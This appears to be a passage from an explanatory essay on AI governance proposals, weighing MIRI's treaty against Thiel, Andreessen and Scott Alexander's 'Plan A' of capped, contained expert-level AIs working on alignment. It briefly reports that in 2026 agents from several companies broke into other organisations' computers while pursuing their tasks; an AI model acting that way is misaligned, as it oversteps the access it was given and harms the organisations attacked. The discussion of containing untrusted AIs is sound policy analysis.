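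This is a good answer for the first few years of a treaty, but a weaker one if the research ban fails and dangerous AI can run on ordinary computers. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and say it would be wrong to try. The coalition would then have to give up the ban or become much more like what Thiel fears. But his argument gives no reason to think that AI is safe. His warning is also complicated by his co-founding of Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies, police forces and intelligence agencies.

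### The accelerationists

Accelerationists want AI to develop as fast as possible. Marc Andreessen is the best-known investor among them, and his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 has much in common with Max More's creed of 1996. Andreessen cites Hayek's argument against central planning, and his list of patron saints includes David Friedman and John Galt, the hero of *Atlas Shrugged*. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder.

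In an essay that June, Andreessen had argued that AI is a program that people own and control, and that it no more wants to kill anyone than a toaster does. He also suspected that large companies were using fear of AI to get rules that would keep out competitors, and he thought the greatest danger was that China would win.

His suspicion of large companies is reasonable, but MIRI's proposal would stop those companies too. It would also bind China, though only if China agreed. Later events have weakened the claim about wishes. Yudkowsky had claimed only that an AI must be very good at pursuing a goal to be dangerous, not that it must be alive or conscious. In 2026 several companies' agents broke into other organisations' computers while trying to complete their tasks, not out of hatred.

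The point about lives is harder to answer, and Yudkowsky made it himself in 2000. The blogger Scott Alexander takes it seriously in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), his account of a proposal by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project. He thinks that preventing technological progress is historically one of the worst bets a society can make, and that a rule against blocking technology "unless it's justified" is useless because everyone who blocks a technology thinks it is justified. He makes an exception for AI because he expects it to bring growth and cures much sooner than Andreessen predicts, even if it is slowed down. He concedes that he is wrong about everything if AI turns out to be less powerful than that.

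Like MIRI's treaty, Plan A begins with the United States and China taking joint control of AI chips. The forecasters estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, but they think a halt lasting many decades would probably fail. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years. A country could also use hidden chips to build a dangerous AI, though they calculate that this would take more than a decade.

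The two governments would therefore jointly raise the limit on AI until it reached the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s. They would then stop raising it for about ten years and use those AIs, locked inside guarded data centres, to work on alignment. This would avoid the indefinite ban on research that Alexander thinks could require authoritarian measures.

Scher and colleagues had already called relying on AI to solve alignment "an irresponsible gamble". They think early AGIs may not be clever enough to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to use. They also doubt anyone could be confident that such AIs were trustworthy or securely contained. Plan A's supporters would accept that danger to avoid depending on a treaty that must last for decades. MIRI would rather risk the treaty collapsing, and would try to keep the ban in place for as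 long as alignment takes.
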